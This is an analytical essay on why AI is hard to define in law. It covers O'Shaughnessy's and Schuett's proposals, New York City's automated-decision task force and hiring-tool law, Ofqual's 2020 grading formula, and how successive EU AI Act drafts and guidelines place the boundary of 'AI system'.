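# Matt O'Shaughnessy on the Problem of Defining AI for Regulation

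## The essay's argument: two trade-offs and a broad starting point

Artificial intelligence has no agreed definition among researchers or in law. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term in the grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, and people have since applied it to chess programs, machine translation, face matching and chatbots. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. This vagueness causes few problems for researchers, but it matters more in legislation. If a law puts duties on the makers of "AI systems", a company, and later perhaps a judge, has to work out whether a given product meets the definition, and therefore whether its maker has those duties.

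*One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* is a short essay on this difficulty. Matt O'Shaughnessy published it on 6 October 2022 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank where he was a visiting fellow. He had moved into policy after a doctorate in machine learning at Georgia Tech, and he wrote the essay for people who draft laws and regulations. He argues that nobody can write a universal definition of AI, but that lawmakers can usually write one that suits their particular purpose. To do so, they have to settle two trade-offs, one about vocabulary and one about breadth. He thinks they should start with a broad definition.

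A legal definition can cover too much (over-inclusive) or too little (under-inclusive), and the legal scholar Jonas Schuett gives an example of each in *A Legal Definition of AI* (2019). A law that defines AI as any machine able to achieve goals would cover pocket calculators, which no legislator set out to regulate. If the law instead covers only computers that pass the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, it leaves out self-driving cars because they don't converse, however dangerous they may be. Whether a definition is too broad or too narrow depends on its purpose, so wording that would ruin a safety law might work well for a research grant.

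### Human-based and capability-based wording

O'Shaughnessy calls a definition human-based if it describes AI by comparison with human intelligence. His example is the US Department of Defense's 2018 strategy, which defines AI as the ability of machines "to perform tasks that normally require human ...". A capability-based definition describes AI by specific technical competencies. His example is the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, which describes a "machine-based system" that produces "predictions, recommendations, or decisions".

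O'Shaughnessy argues that human-based definitions adapt to new technology, so legislators don't need to amend them when engineers switch methods. He points to AI researchers, whose vague definitions drew funding to a wide range of problems and held the field together while opinion about the best methods changed dramatically. He also thinks definitions that leave out technical traits make it easier for regulators to consider the setting in which people use a system, which they must do to understand its effects.

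Capability-based definitions have the advantage of legal precision. A company can more easily check whether its product makes recommendations than whether it does something that takes intelligence, and O'Shaughnessy considers this certainty good for both innovation and the rule of law. But such definitions become outdated quickly unless they target a very specific problem. The OECD's list of outputs omitted "content", so it arguably left out programs that generate pictures or text. By 2022, a draft of the EU's AI Act, which had borrowed the list, included "content".

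The case for human-based wording is weaker than he suggests, because "normally" can be read in two ways. If it refers to the present, a task that machines perform routinely no longer normally requires human intelligence, so systems drop out of the definition as they succeed. McCarthy complained of this habit in a remark that Schuett quotes: "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Greg Allen (2020), in *Understanding AI Technology*, a guide for officers and managers from the Pentagon's AI centre, calls the definition "a bit of a moving target" and gives tax-preparation software as an example. Vendors sold it as artificial intelligence in the 1980s, but hardly anyone calls it that now. On this reading, a law using the definition would stop covering a technology at about the time the technology became common.

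Allen himself prefers to read the department's sentence historically, so that a task counts if it required human intelligence before machines took it over. Tax software then remains AI, as do decades-old aircraft autopilots and missile guidance systems. On this reading, nothing ever leaves the definition, and it grows with every task that engineers automate. It is hard to see what would exclude the calculator, since clerks once did long division. Human-based wording is therefore stable only on a very broad reading. That might not trouble O'Shaughnessy, who wants broad statutes, but he does not address the ambiguity, and a company subject to a statute with this wording could not tell which reading a court would choose. The ambiguity mattered little in the Pentagon's own document, because a strategy creates no offences. The Department of Defense also followed its sentence with examples such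 as recognizing patterns and making predictions, which are capabilities, so even the model human-based definition relies partly on capabilities.

There is some evidence that human comparisons mislead officials. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed two samples of AI researchers (98 and 86 people) and compared their views with the definitions in published policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions that stress technical function, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues argue that functional definitions cover more of the technology already in use, whereas comparisons with humans best fit hypothetical future machines. They mention earlier findings that municipal employees did not regard automated license plate readers as AI, although these rely on optical character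 recognition. So officials can interpret wording that O'Shaughnessy recommends for its breadth as covering only a narrow set of technologies.

Capability-based definitions differ from technique lists, which name the methods that count as AI, such as machine learning. A technique list goes out of date when engineers invent a method that is missing from it, even if the new system does exactly what the old one did. A capability-based definition still works when methods change, but it goes out of date when systems begin to do something new, as happened with generated content. Schuett is more hopeful about capability-based definitions than O'Shaughnessy. He expects them to last, but calls the durability of definitions by design unknown, since today's techniques may fall out of use. Much of the disagreement is explained by how general the capability is. Schuett is thinking of capabilities like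 physical interaction with the environment, or making decisions without human involvement. It is difficult to imagine progress making those obsolete, while a list of output types is more likely to go out of date.

O'Shaughnessy's term "capability-based" concerns what a system does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) later uses the same term for rules that apply once a model's size crosses a numerical threshold, measured for example by the amount of computation used to train it or its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets).

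### Complex systems only, or classical algorithms too

The other trade-off is about scope, or which systems a law covers. Lawmakers can limit a law to complex modern systems, especially deep learning systems, which are large neural networks trained on data. Or they can include classical algorithms, meaning fixed procedures and long-established statistical methods. O'Shaughnessy's extreme example of complexity at the time was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had billions of parameters and cost millions of dollars to train.

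He grants that complex systems bring dangers of their own. They can fail without warning in conditions that their training data did not reflect, as when an autonomous car meets an object it does not recognise and skids to a halt. Their reasoning is often too convoluted to condense into an explanation that a user could follow. A law that covered only these systems would also be easier to enforce and comply with, and would spare officials arguments like the one in New York City, where a task force on automated decisions got stuck on whether spreadsheet formulas counted.

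He contrasts this with the harm that comes from the data. An image generator asked for pictures of corporate executives may return mostly white men because its training data reflect past discrimination. A simple formula applied blindly to historical records can reproduce the same pattern, and the algorithm that British regulators used for exam grades in 2020 was of this older statistical kind. He thinks the harm may even be harder to catch in simple methods, because they look mathematical and therefore objective.

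This argument works well for discrimination, where the fault lies in the records, however simple or complex the system is. It is weaker for a law aimed at opacity or unpredictable failure, because a short formula that anyone can read has little of either. Both of O'Shaughnessy's example definitions are broad enough to include simple systems. The Pentagon's covers tax software, and the OECD's covers a straight line fitted through last year's sales figures, because the line yields a "prediction". A legislature that wants to regulate only complex systems therefore has to add another criterion, whichever vocabulary it picks.

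### The recommendations

O'Shaughnessy's advice starts with situations in which lawmakers can do without a definition because precision is not essential. His example is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021. Its drafters said they did not aim to provide one single definition, because it would have to change with the technology, and concentrated on the features of AI that matter ethically. The same paragraph still gives a loose human-based definition, describing AI systems as processing information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", and then an open-ended list of methods. A loose definition was enough because states apply the text voluntarily and no company faces a penalty under it.

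Common law offers another way around the problem of defining AI. Judges can let a term's meaning evolve from case to case, and legislators can help them by stating the law's purpose in its text. Liability can also avoid the problem in some settings, because a rule that makes a firm pay for a particular kind of harm may apply whether or not AI caused it.

Elsewhere he proposes that the legislature pass a broad statute, with a human-based definition that covers both classical and complex systems, and that regulatory agencies then write precise capability-based rules under it. Agencies can talk to the companies concerned, revise their rules faster than a parliament can amend a statute, and address narrow problems. He saw the draft EU AI Act, which sorted AI applications by level of risk, as a version of this approach that would work if officials could easily update the list of applications at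 each level.

Canada tried a similar approach with its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have governed "high impact systems" but left the meaning of that phrase to later regulations. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) recounts that legal scholars objected to the gap and that the bill never passed. One failed bill is weak evidence against the whole design, but it shows a problem that O'Shaughnessy does not address. When the precise rules come later, legislators have to vote on duties before anyone knows who will be subject to them.

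O'Shaughnessy's last recommendation settles the trade-off over scope. He says regulators should default to a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement would otherwise be unworkable or where they are targeting a harm that only specific complex algorithms produce. The enforcement exception could cover many cases. A city agency that objects to having its spreadsheets regulated, for example, is complaining about workability, and O'Shaughnessy gives no test for deciding when such a complaint is sound.

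### Schuett's case against defining AI at all

Three years earlier Schuett had come to a harsher conclusion. No definition of AI meets the requirements for a legal definition, he argued, so policymakers should stop using the term to fix what a law covers. He set out five requirements:

| Requirement | What it demands | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness | The definition is neither over- nor under-inclusive for the law's goal | Proportionality in EU law |
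| Precision | One can clearly tell whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty in EU law; the US doctrine against vague statutes |
| Comprehensiveness | People without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, understand and apply it | The same two doctrines |
| Practicability | Companies and courts can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have | Good legislative practice |
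| Permanence | It will not soon need updating | Good legislative practice |

Schuett then tested three definitions against the list: the Turing test, McCarthy's account of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and the textbook notion of an agent that picks the action with the best expected result. They did tolerably well on permanence. They were less precise, because McCarthy's definition replaces one difficult word, "intelligence", with another, "goal", and a court could not run a Turing test every time a defendant disputed that a system was AI. The main failure was over-inclusiveness, which Schuett considers inherent in the term "AI". Game-playing programs and medical diagnosis tools both count as AI, but the risks they pose have little in common, so no single definition can match what a regulator wants to control.

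Schuett recommends starting from the risk instead of the term "AI". Policymakers choose a risk to address, identify the property of the system responsible for it, and define that property. The property may be the system's design (reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward signals), its use (facial recognition) or its capability (making decisions without human involvement). Since most of these properties are too broad on their own, Schuett would combine two to four of them. For example, a rule could cover software that doctors use for diagnosis and that works by supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Different chapters of one law can have different scopes.

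Later surveys support his account of the problem more than his solution. Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, scored the definitions in American, British, EU and Brazilian proposals and rated none of them appropriate for regulation. One British bill defined AI by "cognitive abilities", which they thought left too much to subjective judgement. But they built their scoring scheme to help legislators write a better definition, so they presumably believe one is possible. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's work and remain ambiguous, especially about where an AI model ends and the system around it begins.

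Schuett and O'Shaughnessy both reject a universal definition and want drafters to start from the law's purpose. To cope with constant updating, Schuett even suggests putting a very broad definition in the statute and a more specific one in administrative rules, which is close to what O'Shaughnessy proposes. They differ over which mistake is worse. Schuett treats over-inclusion as a legal defect, because EU law forbids measures that go further than their objectives require. O'Shaughnessy worries more about the harmful system that nobody thought to cover. Schuett's method runs that risk, because a law that lists uses will miss a crude scoring formula in a use that is not on the list. How much this difference matters depends on whether the definition alone creates duties. If it does, Schuett's objection applies in full, but a broad definition does little damage if, for example, the maker of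 a calculator it covers owes nothing until someone puts the calculator to a risky use.

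## Simple algorithms that caused harm: New York City and the UK exam grades

O'Shaughnessy's two main examples show opposite problems with defining AI. The New York City task force struggled with a broad definition, while a narrow one would have missed the formula used for British exam grades in 2020. New York's later law on hiring software, which the essay does not mention, is a better test of O'Shaughnessy's advice than either example.

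### The New York task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a critical history by researchers and civil rights groups, describes how the bill changed. City officials objected that publication would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft called for a public list of systems, but by December the Council had removed every disclosure duty and left only a task force with 18 months to write recommendations. The Council passed the bill by 47 votes to 0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018.

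The law defined an automated decision system as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that are "used to make or assist in making decisions", whether or not the algorithms came from machine learning. Almost any office software fits this definition. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) wrote in its final report that a clerk who types numbers into a spreadsheet, adds them up with a formula and looks at the total might be using an automated decision system.

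O'Shaughnessy describes a city agency raising this objection at a hearing, and officials also raised it inside the task force. In Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, Albert Fox Cahn, who attended meetings in place of his employer, writes that officials warned of rules that would cover every calculator and Excel document, and proposed limiting the work to algorithms and advanced machine learning. Cahn considers this a straw man, since some of the most powerful automation in government still runs on Excel or simple scripts. Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, also wanted spreadsheets to be eligible. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, she argued that a system's purpose should guide whether it counts. A spreadsheet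 used to weight the factors in a benefits claim would then qualify, but one used to track office furniture would not.

The rest of the statute weakens the spreadsheet objection. Local Law 49 also defined an "agency automated decision system", which had to relate to rules, policies or actions "that impact the public". The task force had to advise on six topics, all limited to these systems, so the furniture spreadsheet was already excluded. One topic was which of these systems should face oversight, so the Council had left the narrowing to the task force. Because the recommendations were not binding, no agency acquired any duty when its software met the definition.

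Even so, the task force spent a great deal of time on the definition. It made this an early priority in the summer of 2018 and was still mainly debating it that winter. City & State's *Automated Decision Systems under study* (2019) reported that in April 2019, nearly a year in, the chair told the Council that members were still working on it. In May the task force published a checklist for recognising automated decision systems, and members publicly disagreed about that too. They never agreed on an alternative to the statutory wording.

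O'Shaughnessy says that by the end the task force's ambitions had shrunk to defining which systems should be subject to oversight. Its November 2019 report goes further, recommending a central office for these systems, an online portal for the public's questions and a process for checking whether a system disproportionately affects protected groups. Instead of defining the systems, the report proposes ranking them by factors such as complexity, use of personal information and the size and permanence of their effects on people, so that agencies would examine the most important ones first. But it leaves most of the detail to the future office, and it does not give that office the enforcement powers some members wanted. Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer on the day he released the report. Whittaker told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*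 that the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

Two other members blamed the city's secrecy. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, said that the city had not identified a single system to them despite numerous requests. The day before the hearing, officials suggested for the first time that they might provide two examples. Members had begun to develop forms for collecting specific details from a system's developers and operators, but the city made them abandon the forms at the start of 2019 for reasons that remained unclear. According to Cahn, the city already held documents on the performance and intended use of dozens of systems. The task force eventually reviewed four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

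Some task force members resisted reviewing examples, partly because, they said, it was hard to tell which tools met the broad definition. The breadth did make borderline cases hard, but outsiders could still name obvious ones. In March 2019 the city comptroller asked the task force's chairs about eight types of automated decision system that agencies were using, and in April AI Now published a chart of known examples drawn from press reports and public documents. The refusal to disclose systems mattered at least as much as the wording of the definition, since a task force with a perfect definition and no systems to look at would probably have written much the same report. Most of the people who tell this story are critics of the city, but the official count of four examples in 18 months supports their account.

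The Council later found a simpler way to exclude trivial spreadsheets without excluding all spreadsheets. A bill from November 2019, which became law in 2022, required agencies to report each year on the systems they used. According to the text quoted by BetaNYC (2021), a civic technology group, the bill exempted tools that handle internal business, such as ordering office supplies, and do not "materially affect the rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests of the public". Richardson (2022) takes a similar approach in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*. She proposes a broad and a narrow definition, both of which stress a system's social effects, and considers exemptions, using email spam filters and accounting software as test cases.

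### Local Law 144 and the employer's discretion

In 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which defines automated employment decision tools as software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses software meeting this definition must have an independent auditor compare its results by race and gender every year. The employer must also publish the audit and notify applicants.

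On technique the statute is broad. It names statistical modelling and data analytics alongside machine learning and AI. But it covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed both parts of the definition in its rules of April 2023. A computer must now have chosen at least some of the inputs and their weights, so a scoring sheet whose weights a manager fixed by hand falls outside. The employer must also use the tool's output in one of three ways:

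- it relies on the output alone;
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- it lets the output overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

Suppose a company gives the software's ranking 40 percent of the weight, the interview 40 percent and the CV 20 percent. The ranking does not outweigh the interview, so the company does not need an audit as long as the ranking is never used to overrule other conclusions. If the company moves five points from the interview to the ranking, it needs one. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers can therefore use identical models and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

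For that study, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect in July 2023. They found 18 audit reports (5 percent) and 13 notices (3 percent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, some may have judged theirs out of scope, and others may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. An employer could also comply by sending its notice by email. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell how many of the remaining employers are violating the law.

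The published audits are also unlikely to be typical. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so if a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 permits a low ratio, but publishing one could expose the employer to a claim under other laws. An employer with a bad result therefore has a strong reason to conclude that Local Law 144 does not cover its tool, and the public can learn little from the published audits about the tools most likely to do harm.

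Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the department acts on complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to make one. *Null Compliance* found no record of any complaints. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless". An audit published by the New York State comptroller in December 2025 largely supports her view. Enforcement still depended on complaints, and the department had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

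### How Ofqual's model set the 2020 grades

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled the summer exams, including the A-levels that decide university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils in that subject from best to worst. The teachers' grades were well above the results of earlier years. Ofqual wanted to keep the national standard steady, so for most classes it kept the ranking and replaced the grades.

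For each subject at each school, the model started with the share of pupils who had received each grade over the previous three years. It then adjusted these shares if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in the GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16. The formula for the share of the class that should get a particular grade was:

P = (1 − r) × H + r × (H + q − p)

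H is the school's historical share of pupils with that grade. The term q is the share that national patterns predict from the 2020 class's GCSE results, and p is the share they predict from the earlier classes' GCSE results. The term r is the fraction of the 2020 class whose GCSE results Ofqual could find. The formula simplifies to H + r × (q − p), so with no GCSE data (r = 0), the school's past results alone determine the grades.

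Take an invented class of 20 pupils, ten of whom Ofqual can match to their GCSE results, so that r is 0.5.

| Grade | School's past share (H) | Expected for past classes (p) | Expected for 2020 class (q) | Model's share (P) | Pupils given this grade | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 15% | 3 | 6 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 8 | 8 |
| C | 40% | 30% | 20% | 35% | 7 | 6 |
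| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2 | 0 |

For grade A the sum is 10 + 0.5 × (30 − 20), or 15 percent, which makes three pupils. The model then goes down the teachers' ranking. The top three get an A, the next eight a B, the next seven a C and the last two a D. Eight of the 20 pupils end up one grade below their teachers' assessment. The pupil ranked fourth loses an A because the school has seldom produced more than a few, and the two at the bottom get a D that no teacher gave. A pupil's own GCSE results make no difference except through the class total. (In a last step Ofqual turned the rankings into notional marks and set national grade boundaries, which could still move pupils who were close to a boundary.)

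A school's past results are a poor guide when it enters only a handful of pupils, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It used the teachers' grades for classes of up to about five pupils, blended them with the model's results for classes of between five and 15, and used only the model's results for larger classes. The exception was statistically reasonable, but it favoured private schools, where small classes are more common, because the teachers' grades were more generous than the model's. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools in England and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

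Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39 percent of the grades in England, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2 percent. Scotland, which used a different model, had gone back to teachers' grades on 11 August after protests. Ministers in England kept the model's grades until 17 August, when they and Ofqual announced that every pupil would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The same rule applied to the GCSE results later that week. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and the most senior civil servant at the education department lost his post.

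### What the cases mean for a broad default

Ofqual's formula fits on one line, which supports O'Shaughnessy's view that simple methods can do serious harm. But the exam grades are a poor example of his claim that such harm is hard to notice, because pupils could compare their results with the grades their teachers expected, and the policy lasted four days. The New York hiring tools fit the claim better, since a rejected applicant has nothing to compare the decision with and usually no audit to read.

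It is less clear that a broader definition would have protected the pupils. Britain had no AI statute in 2020, so no definition of AI exempted Ofqual. A broad statute would have helped only if it had also imposed a useful duty. A duty to publish the method or test it in advance might not have been enough, because Ofqual had compared several models before choosing this one and published a long technical report on results day. Its main mistake was to judge individuals by their school's record, a choice it made knowingly.

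The EU's data protection regulation, which was still in force in Britain, might have applied to the exam grades. It restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", however complex the technology is. Ofqual maintained that the grading involved no automated decisions, because teachers and exam-board staff took part. New York employers can make a similar argument when they don't let the software's score outweigh the interview. O'Shaughnessy's trade-off over scope concerns only the complexity of the system. A legislature could follow his advice and cover even spreadsheets, but still exclude most of the systems it cares about by using a word like "solely" or "substantially".

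The New York task force is only a weak objection to O'Shaughnessy's broad default. The definition there was clumsy, but exempting tools without public effects would have dealt with most of the complaint. Broad definitions also last. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) note in *Defining Technologies of our Time* that technology-neutral definitions of automated decision systems needed no update after ChatGPT appeared, while definitions based on capabilities did. Local Law 144 suggests that the default should also be broad about the human role, covering any tool that contributes to a decision. If that brings in too many tools, the law could let employers claim an exemption but make them report the tool and their reasons to the regulator. Officials would then know which systems had been left out and could check the reasons.

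## The EU AI Act: how each draft moved the boundary

The EU AI Act is a bigger test of O'Shaughnessy's advice than New York's laws, because it applies one definition of AI to almost every industry in 27 countries. That definition went through several versions between 2019 and 2024. Logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades, is a good example for comparing the versions because it is a borderline case under most of them.

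Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It gives a computer the records of past borrowers, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", and the computer finds the weights that best separate the two groups. With only two facts about each applicant, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

z = −3 + 4 × (debts ÷ yearly income) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

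An applicant who owes half a year's income and has never missed a payment has a z of −1, which gives a 27 percent chance of default. One missed payment raises z to −0.2 and the chance to 45 percent. If the bank rejects everyone above 30 percent, it rejects the applicant because of that missed payment. The formula is about as short as Ofqual's, but no loan officer chose the 4 or the 0.8.

### The 2021 draft and the technique list

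The OECD's definition of May 2019 covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for "human-defined objectives", and it names no techniques. Custis, Walker and colleagues trace its influence on later laws. The definition covers the loan model because the model makes a prediction for a purpose the bank chose, and the prediction affects who gets a loan. This creates no legal duties for the bank, since the OECD's text is only a recommendation to governments.

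The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It added "content" to the OECD's outputs and put the words "such as" in front of the list. It also limited the definition to "software" developed with techniques named in an annex. This technique list had three parts:

- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down;
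- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

The loan model is in twice over, as machine learning from labelled examples and as a statistical approach.

The words "such as" resolve much of O'Shaughnessy's complaint about the missing "content" because they make the listed outputs examples, so the definition can cover kinds of output the drafters didn't think of. The gap may also have been smaller than he suggested. When the OECD added "content" to its own definition in 2023, it called the change a clarification, since text and images are technically a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions.

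Most of the criticism of the draft concerned the technique list. Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, set out objections that he had put to a joint session of German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021. He argued that any program that computes a mean uses a statistical procedure, so the draft would classify almost all software as AI and expose every company to unforeseeable risks. He preferred rules for specific uses that did not mention AI. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *Report on the definition of 'AI' in the EU AI Regulation*, also called the definition "so sweeping" that it would impose significant costs on the European economy, and asked for a narrower one. Glauner also pointed out that the word "software" left out AI built entirely in hardware.

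Defenders of a broad definition thought the law should cover simple methods. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, pointed out that a linear regression is as opaque as a neural network to a rejected applicant who gets no explanation. Even the most rudimentary automated process can do damage if someone's records contain an error, and examples of racial and gender bias in computer programs go back to the 1970s. They also warned that a narrow definition would encourage developers to avoid the rules. If the Act covered only machine learning, a developer could train a model and then rewrite it as step-by-step code, or choose a less accurate method. Many products mix machine learning with hand-written rules, so companies would have to argue about which parts the Act covered.

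Renda and Engler replied to the charge of overregulation that a system had to pass through two filters before any duty applied. The first was the technique list, which is a poor answer to Glauner because that list was what let in the program that computes a mean. The second is a much stronger answer, because the draft placed its main requirements only on high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be less than 10 percent of the total. A program that averages sales figures might have been "AI" under the draft, but its maker would have had almost no obligations. Glauner was right about how far the definition reached, but he treated meeting it as if it meant having to comply with the high-risk rules.

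### From techniques to inference

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a narrower text in December 2022. According to the European Commission's notice *Council of EU*, the aim was to separate AI from simpler software. The Council removed statistical approaches from the list of techniques. Under the new wording, quoted in the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a system had to have "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives using "machine learning and/or logic and knowledge based approaches".

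Under the Council's draft, it is arguable whether the loan model counts as AI. Its weights come from labelled examples, which fits the textbook definition of machine learning, but the same calculation is also classical statistics, which the Council had removed. The bank could also have relied on the phrase about autonomy, which Renda and Engler thought might limit the definition to models capable of adaptive decision-making, because its formula does not adapt once it is in use.

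In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition. Objectives could now be "explicit or implicit", and a system had to infer "from the input it receives" how to generate outputs. The OECD explained that a system infers when it computes an output by running its input through a model, as when an image-recognition program turns pixels into a label. The loan model does this when it scores an applicant, so the definition covers it. A formula whose weights the bank's manager made up could arguably qualify too. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in the collection by Custis and colleagues that the revision uses machine-learning terms in confusing ways and is less suitable than the 2019 text.

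Article 3(1) of the final Act, adopted in June 2024, closely follows the revised OECD definition. It drops the list of techniques and replaces "software" with "machine-based", which deals with Glauner's point about hardware. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows this by excluding systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". It also brings back the techniques, listing machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as those that make inference possible.

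This wording covers the loan model because the computer derived its weights from data. It would probably not cover the same formula if a manager had picked the weights by hand, even though the formula would reject the same people. Article 3(1) therefore covers only some classical algorithms, which makes the final Act narrower than O'Shaughnessy recommended.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and formally adopted them on 29 July. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission promised to update the guidelines as new questions arise. The adopted text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements.

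| Element | The Commission's reading | Does the loan model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any computing hardware and software, even quantum or biological | Yes |
| Autonomy | Necessary, but a system has enough if it produces an output by itself from data that a person enters | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | Optional, because the Act says "may" | No, but this makes no difference |
| Objectives | Explicit goals, or implicit ones that its behaviour reveals | Yes |
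| Inference | Indispensable; an AI technique must make it possible | Disputed |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes |
| Influence on an environment | Physical or virtual | Yes |

Inference is the decisive element, since much ordinary software has the others. The Commission interprets it differently from the OECD. It relates the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" mainly to the building of the system, when an AI technique produces the model, and says an element need not be present during both building and use. This should close the loophole that Renda and Engler feared. If the bank copies its trained weights into a spreadsheet, the formula still came from machine learning. But the spreadsheet alone would not show where the weights came from, so a regulator would have to find out.

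Paragraphs 40 to 51 describe what falls outside the definition. Some of these systems can infer "in a narrow manner", but the Commission considers their ability to analyse patterns and adjust their output too limited. It gives four groups:

- **Systems that improve mathematical optimisation.** The examples are machine learning that speeds up the physics in a weather forecast and software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
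- **Basic data processing.** This includes database filters, standard spreadsheets, sales dashboards and software that works out an average from a survey.
- **Classical heuristics, or rules of thumb.** A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions by a fixed rule is outside.
- **Simple prediction.** An example is forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

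The exclusions settle both Glauner's complaint about the mean and the New York argument about spreadsheets, at least for spreadsheets without AI features. They are less consistent about search. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques in paragraph 39, but excludes the chess program, which works by searching, from the definition in paragraph 48.

Paragraph 42 is the most difficult for the bank. It excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Under the paragraph's reasoning, these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and long-established use may be a sign of this.

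A bank's lawyer could read the paragraph as excluding regression itself, since it names the method and logistic regression has a long history. Paragraph 49 also helps the bank because it excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve. On this reading, the loan model and many of the scoring systems that lenders use are excluded.

On the narrower reading, paragraph 42 excludes only systems meant to make a calculation faster or more efficient. Its heading refers to improving optimisation, and the examples that follow are about weather models and satellites. According to paragraph 45, adjustments in such systems improve computational performance without changing how the system makes decisions. The loan model doesn't speed up any calculation. It also closely resembles fraud detection trained on labelled transactions, which the Commission lists as AI in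 paragraph 34. The examples of simple prediction are mostly averages and baselines, while the loan model weighs several facts about each person.

The narrower reading fits the document better. It also fits the rest of the Act, which lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. That entry would have much less effect if it left out one of the standard ways of assessing it. But the drafting is poor enough that the bank's argument is reasonable, so the loan model's status under the guidelines is arguable. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

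Treating a method's age as a sign that it is basic makes the boundary of AI shift over time, because neural networks will eventually be old too. Allen found the same problem in the Pentagon's definition.

The UK exam model would be harder to classify as AI than the loan model, because Ofqual's staff wrote its main formula themselves, as the exclusion for human-defined rules requires. A pupil's lawyer could reply that the model's predictions from GCSE results came from patterns in national data, but Ofqual would probably win the argument.

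### Can officials update the risk lists?

Most AI systems carry almost no duties under the Act, which makes a broad definition much less costly. The Act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk systems heavily and imposes transparency rules on some others, such as programs that generate images. The European Commission says that the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements at all. This is slightly too strong, because Article 4 requires everyone who provides AI systems, or uses them professionally, to take steps on staff training. (General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, some of which depend on a compute threshold.)

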